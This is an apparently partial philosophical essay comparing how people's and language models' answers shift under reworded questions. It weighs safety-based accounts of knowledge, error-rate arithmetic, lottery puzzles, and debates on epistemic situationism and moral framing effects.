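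No people took this test, and it is hard to predict how they would react. Someone who has just read 100 statements about invented places might reasonably suspect that the next question is about one too. Dies and colleagues also counted "neither true nor false" as giving up a statement, so not every change was from a right answer to calling the statement false.

### The same problems for people and models

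Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave the same problems to 142 people and 46 models. Each problem describes an everyday scene with a word missing and offers two completions. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the respondent must say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The right answer is "colder", because the soup is not on the stove.

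People were right 71% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1, two of the strongest models. Gemma 4 12B, a smaller model that was right 61% of the time, made the errors most like people's. Studdiford and Lupyan sorted the problems into 22 groups by topic and format, and Gemma 4 mostly did poorly on the same groups as people did (a correlation of 0.89).

Carelessness doesn't fully explain the human errors. Studdiford and Lupyan repeated questions that participants in a second group of 70 people had got wrong. A wrong first answer made a wrong second answer 3.84 times as likely, and people would even justify their mistakes. But both attempts came in the same session, so some people may have remembered their first answers. The retest also concentrated on wrong answers, so we can't tell from it how many right answers would have become wrong, the figure required for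 the parity argument.

Many of the paired problems differ by a single word, but in most of these pairs the word changes the facts, so the two problems are not rewordings of each other. Moving the soup from the table to the stove, for example, changes the right answer from "colder" to "warmer". A respondent who says "warmer" both times has missed the change. That is a real mistake, but it is closer to the Moses illusion than to giving different answers to two versions of the same question.

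Studdiford and Lupyan came closer to a rewording test by changing a detail that should not affect the answer. When *coffee* was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly said the coffee would get colder. When the coffee was replaced with *stew*, fewer than 1% said the stew would get colder. By the arithmetic for split ballots, at least 78% of people would give different answers to the two problems. Gemma 4 was even more sensitive than people to such details, and its errors correlated with theirs at 0.40.

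Even the questions in this pair request different information, since one is about coffee and the other is about stew. People may also have had a sensible reason for their answer. Because the question mentions a stew and a stove, a reader might assume that Ali is cooking and that the question left out the step where the pot goes on the heat. In that case, people misread the question without forming a false belief about stew on tables.

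Studdiford and Lupyan also examined the models' attention heads, the components that pass information between the words of a text. They wrote six variants of each problem. Three changed a relation that matters to the answer, such as "north" to "south", and three changed incidental content, such as a painting to a mountain. They copied each head's activity from a variant into the model as it worked on the original problem and measured how much the answer changed. This identified some heads that respond mainly to the relation and others that respond mainly to the incidental content.

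When the researchers switched off the heads that respond to content, Gemma 4's answers soon stopped resembling people's. Switching off the heads that respond to relations reduced the resemblance less than switching off heads at random. Studdiford and Lupyan take this as a sign that people also rely heavily on familiar patterns. The experiment supports that claim about the model, but it is weaker evidence about people, because two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons and the same experiment can't be run on people.

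On these problems, weaker models err in much the same direction as people, and the strongest models err less. This is the best evidence against the idea that small changes to a question affect only models. It also suggests that the strongest models may be more stable than people on some kinds of question, which fits poorly with a simple claim that models and people are equally stable.

### Changes that should make a difference

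A respondent can also be too stable, giving the same answer when a small change in wording changes the meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes an experiment with 30 moral scenarios, each in two versions with similar wording but different meanings. In one scenario, a man cuts off an elder's beard to *shame* him in the first version and to *shave* him in the second.

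In another scenario, someone always pays off their debts before buying things for themselves. People gave this an average moral rating of 2.56, but the average fell to −0.32 when the person paid off their debts before buying food for their children. The average rating from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rose only from 3.7 to 3.81. This is a single item and a small model, but it shows that a low flip rate can mislead, because a respondent who ignores important words in a question will seem consistent.

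In other work on moral judgement, models behave more like people. *A moral Turing test* reports that language models' judgements shift with the framing of a scenario, as people's do, and that the shifts may be larger in GPT-3.5. As with the survey questions on abortion, it is unclear how much we can learn about knowledge from these shifts.

### What a fair comparison needs

Graham's respondents repeated 65% of their right answers about foreign aid when he asked again, and GPT-4.1 kept 65% of its right answers on SimpleQA through every rewording. This near match is a coincidence, because the people saw the same question twice and chose from four options, while the model had to produce answers to several different wordings. Researchers would have to remove these differences to find out whether people or models change their answers more often.

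Researchers should start by comparing one person with one model. A survey result such as 79% describes a group, not any one person in it. Tjuatja and colleagues took 50 answers from each model to each question and treated them like answers from 50 respondents, but asking one model 50 times is more like asking one person 50 times. If 100 people each took the full test, researchers could say where a given model falls among them, for instance that it changes its answers after rewording more often than 80 of them do.

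Both sides also need the same rewordings, and the same number of them. A respondent's score for being right in every wording falls as researchers add wordings, even if the respondent doesn't change. If errors on different wordings are independent, it falls like this:

| Number of wordings | Right in every wording, if right 95% of the time | Right in every wording, if right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
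| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 86% | 97% |
| 6 | 74% | 94% |
| 9 | 63% | 91% |

Real errors tend to cluster on particular questions, so the fall would usually be slower. But a person tested on three wordings will still look more consistent than an equally good model tested on nine.

People should check the rewordings before anyone answers them. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to write the paraphrases and help check them, and it was also one of the 13 models they tested. It had one of the lower rates of conflict on SimpleQA, perhaps because it rarely declines to answer, but its own phrasing may also be easier for it.

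Each person should meet only one wording of a question per sitting, so that memory has time to fade. For a model, a new conversation for each wording does the same job. Both should also get one wording twice, to measure response instability:

> effect of wording = changes between different wordings − changes between identical wordings

Suppose a person changes 12% of her answers when questions are reworded and 9% when they are repeated verbatim, while a model changes 8% and 0%. Rewording accounts for three percentage points of her changes and all eight of the model's. She is less stable overall, but the model is more sensitive to wording. A strict standard for knowledge would count errors that arise from repetition as well as from rewording, as long as the same question could easily have been asked at another time.

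The model's 0% in this example is partly due to researchers switching off its random choice of words, which they cannot do for a person. Chatbot users normally get the random version. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes a test that used the ordinary web interface, with its default settings, to give ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the exact wording, options and rating scales that people had received in earlier studies. A thorough comparison would test each model with the randomness on and off.

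People and models also have to be scored the same way. Markers should not know whether an answer came from a person or a model. People and models should both be free to say "I don't know", and those answers should be counted separately. In the moral reasoning study, when a model refused to answer, the researchers told it to choose one of the options. If people can skip a question, that instruction could turn a harmless refusal into an error that only the model makes. The rule for excusing slips and misreadings also has to be the same for both.

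Neither the people nor the models should be able to look things up, which is harder to ensure for people who answer online. Some may paste the questions into a chatbot, and the study would then be comparing models with models. Studdiford and Lupyan checked for this by seeing whether their participants fell into two groups, one with answers suspiciously close to the models', and found no sign of it.

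A test comparing people and models on reworded questions should include many facts that both can be expected to know. SimpleQA is a poor choice because GPT-4.1 knew well under half the answers and most people would probably know very few. The test should also include some pairs of questions that look like rewordings but have different answers, to catch respondents who aren't reading closely.

Such a study would take a fairly modest amount of participants' time. Each person would answer 100 questions in five wordings, with one wording repeated, over six sittings of 100 questions. For 100 people, that makes 60,000 answers, or about 250 hours in total at 15 seconds an answer.

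## Would a strict standard deny people ordinary knowledge?

Nobody has yet tested people and models on the same checked rewordings, so there is still no direct test of the parity argument's claim about people on facts like their own address. But researchers can still infer a good deal from what they already know.

The argument is valid as long as "answer" means an answer that the respondent believes, but it supports conclusions only about the answers its evidence covers. Models get some fair rewording wrong on many of the questions they answer correctly, even after allowing for the recorded flips that are really refusals. On a strict standard, models therefore don't know those answers, but the argument doesn't show that they lack knowledge of the others. Similarly, some people who answer a question about the federal budget correctly get it wrong a few weeks later, and a strict standard would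 deny that they knew the answer. The argument would threaten ordinary knowledge only if people also made such errors about facts they have known for years.

A sceptic can argue, without running an experiment, that a strict standard would deny people ordinary knowledge. Everyone makes some errors, and a question can be worded in a great many ways. Over enough wordings, even someone with a tiny error rate will very likely get at least one wrong, and under the strict standard one error is enough to rule out knowledge.

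### How fast a small error rate adds up

Suppose a woman gives the right answer to a share p of the fair wordings of some question, and her result on one wording tells us nothing about her result on the next. The chance that she gets n wordings all right is then

> pⁿ

| Right on each wording | 10 wordings | 50 wordings | 200 wordings | 1,000 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.02 | almost 0 |
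| 99% | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.13 | almost 0 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 99.99% | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

We would usually say that someone who answers a question correctly 98% of the time knows the answer, but she has only about one chance in three of answering all 50 wordings of it correctly. If she is right 99.9% of the time, her chance rises to 95%. To have a 95% chance of getting all n wordings right, she needs an error rate of no more than about 0.05/n, which is one error in 1,000 for 50 wordings and one in 20,000 for 1,000 wordings.

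A thousand wordings is a realistic number for one question. If a question has four parts and each can be phrased in five ways, it already has 625 versions. Some will be clumsy, but most will be fair.

The table also overstates how well the respondent meets the strict standard. That standard requires that she not form a false belief in *any* nearby case, which is harder than getting through a sample without error. If her 2% of errors come from particular wordings that always mislead her, a clean run of 50 only means that nobody happened to use one of them. If she instead has a 2% chance of error on every wording, even the one she heard could have led her to a false belief. Under the strict standard, she then has knowledge only if that error does not count as a nearby case.

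### What the independence assumption hides

The calculation treats every wording of every question as equally risky. Real errors bunch together on particular questions, which changes how much knowledge the strict standard takes away. Here are three people who each answer questions about 100 facts and are right 98% of the time overall:

| How the 98% comes about | Facts that survive 10 wordings | Facts that survive 50 wordings |
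|---|---|---|
| Right on 98% of wordings for every fact | 82 | 36 |
| Always right on 90 facts, right on 80% of wordings for the other 10 | 91 | 90 |
| Always right on 98 facts, always wrong on 2 | 98 | 98 |

The strict standard denies the third person no knowledge, since she never knew the two facts she gets wrong. So we can't infer from an average error rate how much knowledge the standard denies someone.

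The evidence favours the lower rows. Fingerprint examiners changed their decisions mostly on difficult prints, and survey respondents who were certain of a right answer hardly wavered. Models' instability is also concentrated in some questions. In the test of obscure facts by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 was right on 37.4% of wordings on average, but it got every wording right for 25% of the questions. If it had had the same chance of a right answer on every question, it would have got both of any two wordings right only 14% of the time.

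Independence can also fail between attempts at a single question. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) describes a test in which four models answered about 400 questions, each in seven equivalent wordings and five times per wording, with some randomness in their choice of words. Two answers to different wordings disagreed more often than two answers to the same wording. The share of questions a model got right on all five attempts was 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points lower when each attempt used a different wording than when all five used the same one. The gap was significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. Even with the randomness switched off, repeated runs of one wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

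Fifty attempts are therefore a much harder test if their wordings differ substantially. Fifty wordings that differ only in politeness are probably equivalent to a handful of substantially different ones. If a person answers wrongly only when the question contains the phrase "Australian city", a test without that phrase will never find the error, however long it is.

### How many rewordings count?

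Whether people meet a strict standard depends on which rewordings count as nearby cases, and the safety condition doesn't specify them. If every fair wording in the language counts, people will fail on any fact for which some wording, however rare, would lead them to a false belief. They may well pass on their own names, but it would be bold to claim that none of thousands of wordings could mislead them about their country's capital, a date they learned at school or a colleague's job title. Some philosophers would accept that result because of experiments in which trivial features of a situation change how people think.

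Suppose instead that an answer has to stay right only under the few wordings the asker was most likely to use. People would then keep nearly all their ordinary knowledge, but models would keep a lot too. When GPT-4.1 answered a question about an obscure fact correctly, it also answered every rewording correctly about two times in three, even with refusals counted as failures. It would presumably do better on well-known facts, and it is an old model. The narrowest standard counts only the wording actually used, so it never matters if the answer changes under another wording.

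It is hard to treat answers that flip when a question is reworded as ruling out knowledge in models but not in people. A standard that tests a wide enough range of wordings to fail most models' answers also threatens to deny people ordinary knowledge. Narrowing the range enough to protect people lets many models' answers pass.

Experimenters still have to choose how many wordings to test. Lunardi and colleagues used six and found that only a minority of their 34 models consistently gave the same answer to all versions of a question. Even the most robust models were inconsistent on some questions. Adding more wordings could shrink the consistent group but not enlarge it. *Position* (2025), which argues that tests of AI need a theory of what they measure, compares a model's performance on a question's original phrasing with its average over a larger set of phrasings. It uses the larger set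 to check whether a conclusion is stable, and argues that no set of phrasings reveals the model's true ability.

Perhaps closeness could set the range of relevant wordings. Dutant (2010), in *Two Notions Of Safety*, distinguishes what could have happened in the specific circumstances (counterfactual closeness) from what would normally happen (normalized closeness). A survey interviewer who reads from a script could hardly have used other words, so on the counterfactual notion her respondents face almost no rewordings. But the same is true of a model taking a standard test, because a program sends it each question word for word. On the normalized notion, the relevant wordings are those that people normally use, whether a person or a model is answering. Both notions narrow the range, but neither sets different ranges for people and models.

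It would be strange if a chatbot didn't know the answer to one user's question about Australia because of what other users were typing, as a puzzle about falling marbles illustrates. Other users' wordings might seem to matter because a popular chatbot answers the same question for thousands of people, so it actually receives wordings that a person only might have heard.

### Small chances of error are everywhere

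Tiny risks were a problem for the strict standard long before anyone tested chatbots. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio's *Knowledge and Objective Chance* begins with someone who has just dropped a marble and believes that it will land on the floor. According to quantum mechanics, there is a minute chance that the marble will pass through the house and come to rest on the ground underneath. If everything with any chance of happening counts as a nearby case, she doesn't know that the marble will land on the floor, and nobody knows much about the future, since nearly every prediction has some chance of being false.

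The obvious repair is to say that an outcome with a tiny chance is not nearby. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio argue that this isn't enough:

1. Anything with a *high* chance of happening could easily happen, so it happens in at least one nearby case.
2. Millions of people drop a marble at the same moment, and each believes that her own marble will land on the floor.
3. It is very likely that at least one marble somewhere will fall through. (If the chance for each marble were one in a million, far more than it really is, and five million people dropped one, the chance would be over 99%.)
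4. So in some nearby case one of these people has a false belief, and she doesn't know where her marble will land.
5. But they all have equally good evidence. It would be arbitrary to say that only some of them know. If none of them does, then whether one woman knows where her marble will land depends on how many strangers are dropping theirs.

In his *Reply to John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio*, Williamson points out that the central difficulties arise for all but the most extreme theories of knowledge. That is fair, but it doesn't remove them for the safety condition.

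Williamson answers by separating safety from probability altogether. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument, which uses the everyday meaning of "safe". If a man was safe from being shot by X, by Y, by Z and by anyone else, then he was safe from being shot. That inference works if "safe" means that the man is not shot in any nearby case, but it fails if "safe" means "at small risk", because four separate risks of 4% combine to about 15%. On Williamson's view, a case can be remote because it goes against a relevant trend, even if the trend is not a strict law of nature. Marbles tend to land on floors, so the case where one falls through a house is remote, and everyone who dropped a marble knows where it will land. He accepts that people can sometimes know things that were objectively improbable.

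The drawback is that something can now have a high chance of happening without happening in any nearby case. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio object that this threatens the link between knowledge and danger that made the safety condition attractive. If there is a high chance that a climber will die on a route, it is hard to deny that she could easily die on it.

Pritchard measures closeness by how much would have to change, as in his contrast between the lottery and the newspaper. Sixty golfers would need sixty extraordinary shots to all hit a hole-in-one, so we can know that they won't. A man without a lottery ticket can know that he will be too poor for a safari this year, but he doesn't know this if he has a ticket for tomorrow's draw, because a few balls falling differently could make him rich. This measure handles many examples well, but *Safety, Skepticism, and Lotteries* (2012) argues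 that any version of safety that explains why we don't know a ticket will lose also leads to scepticism. A heart attack in an apparently healthy person may also take only a small change, in which case few of us know where we will be living next year.

The two answers differ on rewordings. On Pritchard's measure, a fair rewording is about as close as a case can be, since the asker only has to choose a different word. On Williamson's view, a slip may be remote if it goes against a strong trend. A woman who has given her address correctly thousands of times could know it despite some chance of getting it wrong today. A model that gives the right capital in 9,999 wordings out of 10,000 shows an equally strong trend, so on this view its one error should be equally remote.

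A model's random choice of words complicates this. If the software gives the wrong answer "Sydney" a one in 1,000 chance and picks at random, a different random number is enough to produce it. That is as small a change as a few lottery balls falling differently, so Pritchard's test would count the error as very close. Switching off the randomness would remove most of this problem for models. If random variation in the brain causes some human slips, as Jenke and King's voting experiments suggest, the lottery comparison applies to those slips too.

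Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio also consider counting only errors made by the person whose knowledge is in question. That protects the people with the marbles, because one person's error no longer counts against another. But a chatbot that is wrong one time in 1,000 and is answering 10,000 users will almost certainly be telling some of them something false, so this version doesn't protect it if it counts as a single believer. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio also discuss a version that considers only whether the particular belief could easily have been false, which protects the chatbot's other answers as well as the people's beliefs. So whether a model does worse than people here depends partly on whether its thousands of conversations belong to one believer, which is unrelated to flips.

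### Would a graded standard separate people from models?

Another way out is to allow some error. Suppose a respondent can know an answer only if she gets no more than a share t of the fair rewordings wrong. On any given set of facts, this standard separates people from models only if t falls between their error rates:

| Person's error rate on ordinary facts | Model's error rate on the same facts | Values of t that pass the person and fail the model |
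|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | From 0.5% to just under 5% |
| 0.5% | 1% | From 0.5% to just under 1% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | None |
| 1% | 0.5% | None, and from 0.5% to just under 1% the person fails and the model passes |

In the top row, the difference is large enough that many reasonable values of t give the same verdict. In the second row, someone would have to choose t carefully, and it would look as if they had chosen it to get the result.

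Without a direct comparison, nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. For models newer than those Faghih and colleagues tested, the comparison probably falls lower in the table.

Error rates also vary a great deal from fact to fact. A person might be wrong about her address on one in 10,000 wordings of the question, and about the federal budget on one in three. A model might show a similar spread between France's capital and an obscure date. With t at 5%, each would know the first of these facts but not the second, so a graded standard would separate facts more clearly than it separates people from models.

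Testing a graded standard on a single question takes many wordings. If each wording is an independent trial, a respondent must answer 59 wordings without an error to show with 95% confidence that her error rate on that question is below 5%. She needs 149 to show that it is below 2% and 299 to show that it is below 1%. A perfect score on six wordings, the number Lunardi and colleagues used, only rules out error rates above about 39%. Current studies can still measure how often a model's answers survive rewording, but they can't show that it knows any particular answer by a graded standard.

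Allowing some error also causes problems in cases that have nothing to do with rewording. A lottery ticket loses in nearly all nearby cases, so a standard that tolerates a few errors and counts every case equally wrongly implies that the ticket's owner knows she has lost. Zhao (2020), in *How to Play the Lottery Safely?*, compares this with someone who drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in her apartment building. The bag could snag on the way, but surely she knows that it will end up in the basement. A standard that tolerates a few errors allows her to know this, whereas one that tolerates no error wrongly rules it out along with the ticket owner's supposed knowledge.

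A tolerance for error also allows someone to know two premises without knowing what follows from them. Suppose t is 5%, and a woman has two beliefs that are each true in 96% of nearby cases. She knows both, but they may be true together in only 92% of cases, in which case she doesn't know their combination. As Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio note, even simple decisions usually combine two premises, such as that it is raining and that she should take an umbrella if it is. She could know both without knowing that she should take an umbrella.

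Pritchard (2013), in *There Cannot Be Lucky Knowledge*, tries to avoid the lottery problem by allowing no errors in the closest cases and gradually more in cases further away. Applied to questions, this standard might well favor models more than a flat tolerance would, because models' answers can shift with changes such as scrambled spelling that earlier research found harmless for people. A model could pass if most of its errors came from odd wordings and none from plain ones, while a person misled by a normal phrase would fail.

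Zhao objects that distance is the wrong thing to measure. In his example, Lottie has a lottery ticket with the number 13 and believes from the odds alone that she will lose. A couple of hours later, a chemical reaction makes ball 13 swell until it no longer fits through the machine. Winning would now take a series of changes, so on Pritchard's weighted standard her belief becomes safe and she may now know that she will lose, although nothing about her or her evidence has changed.

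A similar thing could happen with rewordings. Suppose a chatbot gets Australia's capital wrong in just one common wording, and the company replaces its text box with a menu that leaves out that wording. The error is now remote, but the model hasn't changed, and it seems wrong to say that the menu gave it knowledge of the capital. A person would gain knowledge in the same way if their interviewer switched to a printed script that left out the one wording they get wrong. Anyone who finds this absurd for the model has a reason to doubt that the remoteness of a rewording is what matters for people.

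### Replies on behalf of people

Defenders of ordinary knowledge can also correctly point out that most of the famous survey experiments ask for opinions. This removes most of the order and framing effects from the parity argument, but not the retests of factual questions.

The reply only partly applies to models. It applies when a model changes its answers to an opinion poll or its judgement of a moral dilemma, so critics shouldn't cite such changes as evidence that models lack knowledge. But much of the evidence on models comes from questions with right answers, such as questions about obscure facts and mathematics, and the reply doesn't apply to errors on those.

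People also misread questions, and a wrong answer to a misread question needn't involve a false belief. Suppose someone answers 98% of wordings correctly and three quarters of her errors are misreadings. Excluding misreadings lowers her error rate from 2% to 0.5% and raises her chance of making no errors over 50 independent wordings from 0.36 to 0.78. Over 1,000 wordings, that chance is still under 0.01. Excusing misreadings therefore makes the strict standard easier to meet, but the standard could still deny people ordinary knowledge if the range of wordings is wide.

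Models can misread questions too, and the same excuse should apply to them, as long as there is some sign that they answered a different question. Without that limit, someone defending either people or models could call almost every changed answer a misreading, because rewording a question can only affect an answer through how someone reads the words.

The strongest reply is that people still get entrenched facts right when a question is reworded. A person has recalled her address, her name and her country's capital so often that she would probably get them right under any wording. A strict standard would exclude only marginal knowledge, such as half-remembered dates and figures from the news. The bunching of errors supports this, because it means that a person's slips on hard questions are weak evidence of her risk of error on easy ones.

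The strict standard requires zero errors, which data on error rates alone cannot establish. If the standard covers the widest range of wordings, a woman who would give a wrong address in response to one wording out of 100,000 does not know where she lives. Avoiding that conclusion requires either Williamson's idea that a slip against such a strong trend is remote, or a standard that allows rare errors.

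This reply applies almost entirely to models too. Some facts appear thousands of times in their training text, and there is no reason to think that a strong model would get France's capital wrong in any ordinary wording. For models as for people, the strict standard would mostly rule out knowledge at the margin. The two margins may differ greatly in size, and they probably contain different facts. A model may answer consistently about the dates of medieval kings, which most people never learned, but inconsistently on a simple question about where the soup is.

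How much knowledge either loses also depends on how they behave when unsure. Declining to answer doesn't breach the safety condition, so a respondent who often says "I don't know" can know more by the strict standard than one who remembers just as much but always answers.

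## What came of earlier sceptical arguments from human inconsistency?

Philosophers were using human inconsistency to cast doubt on human knowledge before anyone asked whether chatbots know things, in one debate about knowledge in general and another about moral judgement. In both, critics pointed to experiments in which trivial circumstances changed what people thought, and defenders had to say how much a person's views can change and still count as knowledge. Their answers are, in effect, rules for deciding which changes count against knowledge.

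### Three claims that cannot all be true

According to virtue epistemology, a true belief is knowledge only if the person reached it through an intellectual virtue. Reliabilists count any dependable ability as a virtue, including good eyesight, while responsibilists mean character traits such as open-mindedness and intellectual courage.

Alfano, in *Epistemic Situationism*, defends a challenge that he first published in 2012. He argues that three claims cannot all be true:

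1. Almost all people know quite a lot.
2. Knowledge is true belief that a person acquires and keeps through intellectual virtue.
3. Most people's intellectual dispositions are not virtues, because seemingly trivial and irrelevant circumstances easily sway them.

Alfano calls the third claim epistemic situationism. Anyone who accepts it has to become a sceptic or give up the virtue theory, so keeping the other two claims means disputing the psychology.

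Some of Alfano's evidence comes from Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s. People compared the lengths of lines after several others, who were secretly working with the experimenter, had all given the same wrong answer, and many went along with the group. Alfano concludes that most people have, at best, intellectual courage as long as the opposition isn't unanimous. He also cites rules of thumb, such as judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Another part of his evidence is that people seem to be more open-minded when they feel good. Even if people did most of their thinking in good moods, he argues, no single mood would suit every task, because people seem to form more accurate memories in bad ones.

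His scepticism is limited. He sees little reason to doubt perception in normal conditions, so a person still knows there is a table in front of her. He thinks inference is much more open to doubt, and that we should withdraw many claims to knowledge based on supposedly reliable inferences.

In *Vicious minds*, Olin and Doris (2014) also argue that if intellectual virtues must be reliable, the way trivial changes of context affect people's thinking gives us reason to doubt that people have such virtues. Virtue epistemologists can respond by asking for less. But Olin and Doris argue that if a theory stops demanding admirable, dependable abilities in order to fit real people, it will lose much of what made virtue attractive as an account of knowledge.

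Switching to an older theory may not help. Foundationalists hold that justified beliefs rest on basic ones, and coherentists hold that beliefs justify one another by fitting together. Olin (2017) argues in *Is Every Epistemology a Virtue Epistemology?* that both theories face the same empirical challenge, because both require people to have dependable abilities, either to form the basic beliefs or to draw the inferences that hold a system of beliefs together.

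The challenge also applies to the safety condition. Axtell (2017), in *Thinking Twice about Virtue and Vice*, points out that if people's minds are as changeable as Olin and Doris claim, their beliefs are neither safe nor sensitive. He means this as an objection, because it suggests that Olin and Doris's argument threatens knowledge on almost any theory, not only his. If someone could easily have been in a worse mood, and would then have reached a false conclusion, her true belief isn't safe, whatever virtues she has.

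### Asking for less than reliability

The most direct reply is to lower the standard for knowledge. John Turri defines a cognitive ability as a disposition to form true beliefs "at a rate exceeding chance". Heuristics easily meet that definition, so someone who forms a true belief by using one can know it. On true-or-false questions, someone who is right 51% of the time would also meet it. This is a big concession, because reliabilists usually have a much higher rate in mind. Alfano mentions discussions of thresholds of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999.

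Alfano uses a quiz to show why this is too generous. A student has no idea which of four answers is right, so she uses her one chance to have the teacher remove two of them. She had already decided that one of the remaining two was wrong, so she now believes the other, which happens to be correct. She used an ability, since asking for help narrowed the options, and her odds were better than chance, but it is still hard to accept that she knows the answer.

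Duncan Pritchard also lowers the standard for knowledge, but he relies on the surroundings to make up the difference. A visitor who asks a knowledgeable passer-by for directions can end up knowing the way, although she has done very little thinking herself. Pritchard calls this epistemic dependence and argues that people who use heuristics in a friendly environment are in the same position. The quiz is a weaker objection to him than to Turri, because Pritchard also requires that a known belief could not easily have been false. The student's belief fails this safety condition, since the student could easily have ruled out the wrong option beforehand. But Pritchard's account then depends mainly on the safety condition to separate knowledge from luck, and trivial influences threaten that condition too.

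Ernest Sosa keeps the idea of competence but ties it to conditions. In their review of the essay collection *Epistemic Situationism*, which has the same title as Alfano's chapter, Doris and Amaya (2018) describe Sosa's comparison with driving. Bad weather and hectic traffic trouble most drivers, and psychologists have found that people overrate their own driving, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody can drive. Similarly, a person can be competent to judge something when she is sober and the light is good, even if she would do badly otherwise.

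This reply preserves a good deal of knowledge and fits how we normally talk about skills. But a person may not know which conditions her competence depends on. Doris and Amaya ask whether she can take credit for getting something right when she neither chose the favourable circumstances nor realised they mattered. They also doubt that every kind of dependence is equally harmless. An academic's trustworthiness might reasonably differ between subjects, but it shouldn't depend on whether somebody has just praised her for unrelated advice.

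Applied to flips, Sosa's approach means judging a person's competence separately for each kind of question and circumstance. Someone who answers badly when tired can still know what she says when rested. It is harder to see how a question's wording could define such a condition. If "when the question happens to contain the words that help me" counts as one, she is competent whenever she is right.

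### Second thoughts and stubborn individuals

Axtell denies that heuristics must be either virtues or vices. He relies on dual-process theories in psychology, which distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Fast thinking is often reliable on the problems it suits, and slow thinking can monitor it and override a bad first answer. On this view, a person deserves credit for a correct answer from a heuristic unless she used the heuristic outside the range where it works or failed to check it when she should have.

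An error that a person would catch on reflection is therefore less damaging than one she would stand by. But Axtell himself accepts that slow thinking often doesn't engage, and he quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on the "laziness" of the slower system. Someone who could have corrected her answer but didn't still holds a false belief.

He also disputes Alfano's reading of the Asch experiments. About a quarter of Asch's participants never went along with a wrong majority, and others did so nearly every time. Individuals were also highly consistent from one trial to the next, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that circumstances control most people's judgement. Stanley Milgram later found that 41% of French students showed strong independence, against 25% of Norwegian students. Only 1% of the French but 12% of the Norwegians conformed on all 16 trials in which the majority was wrong.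 A 1996 review of 133 such studies in 17 countries found that culture had more influence than factors such as the size of the majority, and that conformity in the United States had fallen since the early 1950s.

Axtell is right that averages hide these differences, but if a quarter of people never gave in, three quarters gave in at least once, on a question whose answer was in plain view. That record is better than Alfano suggests but still far too poor for a standard that allows no error. The participants may still have known the answer, since people can go along with a group without believing it. A participant who named the wrong line to avoid embarrassment had no false belief about its length.

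Some of the evidence has also weakened since Alfano first published his challenge. He reports that recent large attempts to repeat well-known psychological experiments succeeded less than half the time, and that the successful ones usually found smaller effects. By his account, the social effects and the heuristics were reproduced, but were weaker, the mood effects were harder to reproduce, and findings on how bodily sensations and metaphors influence thought could almost never be reproduced. He therefore suggests suspending judgement about his challenge to responsibilists, but thinks the challenge to reliabilism about inference still stands.

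### Sinnott-Armstrong on moral intuitions

The second debate began with a narrower target. Moral intuitionists believe that some moral judgements are justified without any supporting argument. For example, we don't need to infer that torturing a child is wrong from anything else we believe. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objected that framing effects make such judgements untrustworthy. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

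1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where intuitions are unreliable, and ought to know this, then those intuitions are not justified without support from other beliefs.
2. Moral intuitions are unreliable in circumstances where framing affects them.
3. Framing affects them in many circumstances.
4. We ought to know that it does.
5. So in those circumstances, moral intuitions need support from other beliefs.

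The standard example is a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. People are more likely to agree with diverting it when the description mentions saving the five than when it mentions killing the one. The facts are the same either way, so a person who approves under one description and disapproves under the other must be wrong at least once. Critics can therefore show that someone has made an error without settling which moral claims are true. Sinnott-Armstrong sets no exact limit on acceptable error, but says that a belief is not justified if the believer should put its chance of being false as high as 0.45.

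He denies only that moral beliefs can be justified without independent confirmation. A belief that sometimes flips with framing could still be justified if something else supported it. A person unsure of a capital city can check a map, but moral questions have no such reference, so support would have to come from further reasoning. If Alfano is right that inference is among the least reliable things people do, that reasoning may not provide much support. Together, the two sceptical arguments make a stronger case against moral knowledge than either does alone.

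### How many judgements change?

Demaree-Cotton accepts that being very likely to err defeats justification, but points out that a framing effect can be real yet small. The sceptical argument depends on how likely a person's judgement is to change with the frame. Sinnott-Armstrong never estimated this, so Demaree-Cotton did, by subtracting the share of people who agreed with a judgement in one version of an experiment from the share who agreed in the other.

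In one experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, people judged a man who sells a car he knows may be defective and lies about it to the buyer. They rated his behaviour when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Lying to the friend was rated worse than lying to the stranger by 88% of people when the stranger came first, and by 66% when the friend came first. Demaree-Cotton infers that 78% of judgements did not depend on the order. Across the 30 statistically significant effects she collected, the share of judgements that did not change averaged about 80%. She tentatively concludes that this is good enough for a moral intuition to be justified until someone gives a reason to doubt it.

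As with any split ballot, the difference between the groups is only the *smallest* share of people who could have flipped, so her 80% is the largest share that could have stayed the same, apart from sampling error. The arithmetic for split ballots gives the full range for some of her cases:

| Judgement | Agree in one order | Agree in the other | Unchanged, by Demaree-Cotton's estimate | Unchanged, possible range |
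|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying is worse when the victim is a friend | 88% | 66% | 78% | 54% to 78% |
| Diverting the trolley is acceptable | 94% | 78% | 84% | 72% to 84% |
| An act is equally good or bad whether its outcome is lucky or unlucky | 62% | 66% | 96% | 28% to 96% |
| Karl should not divert the trolley (one of several versions) | 32% | 72% | 60% | 4% to 60% |

Demaree-Cotton says that her highest figure, 96%, is surely reliable enough. But the data are also consistent with 72% of people being ones who would have changed their minds, though that extreme is unlikely.

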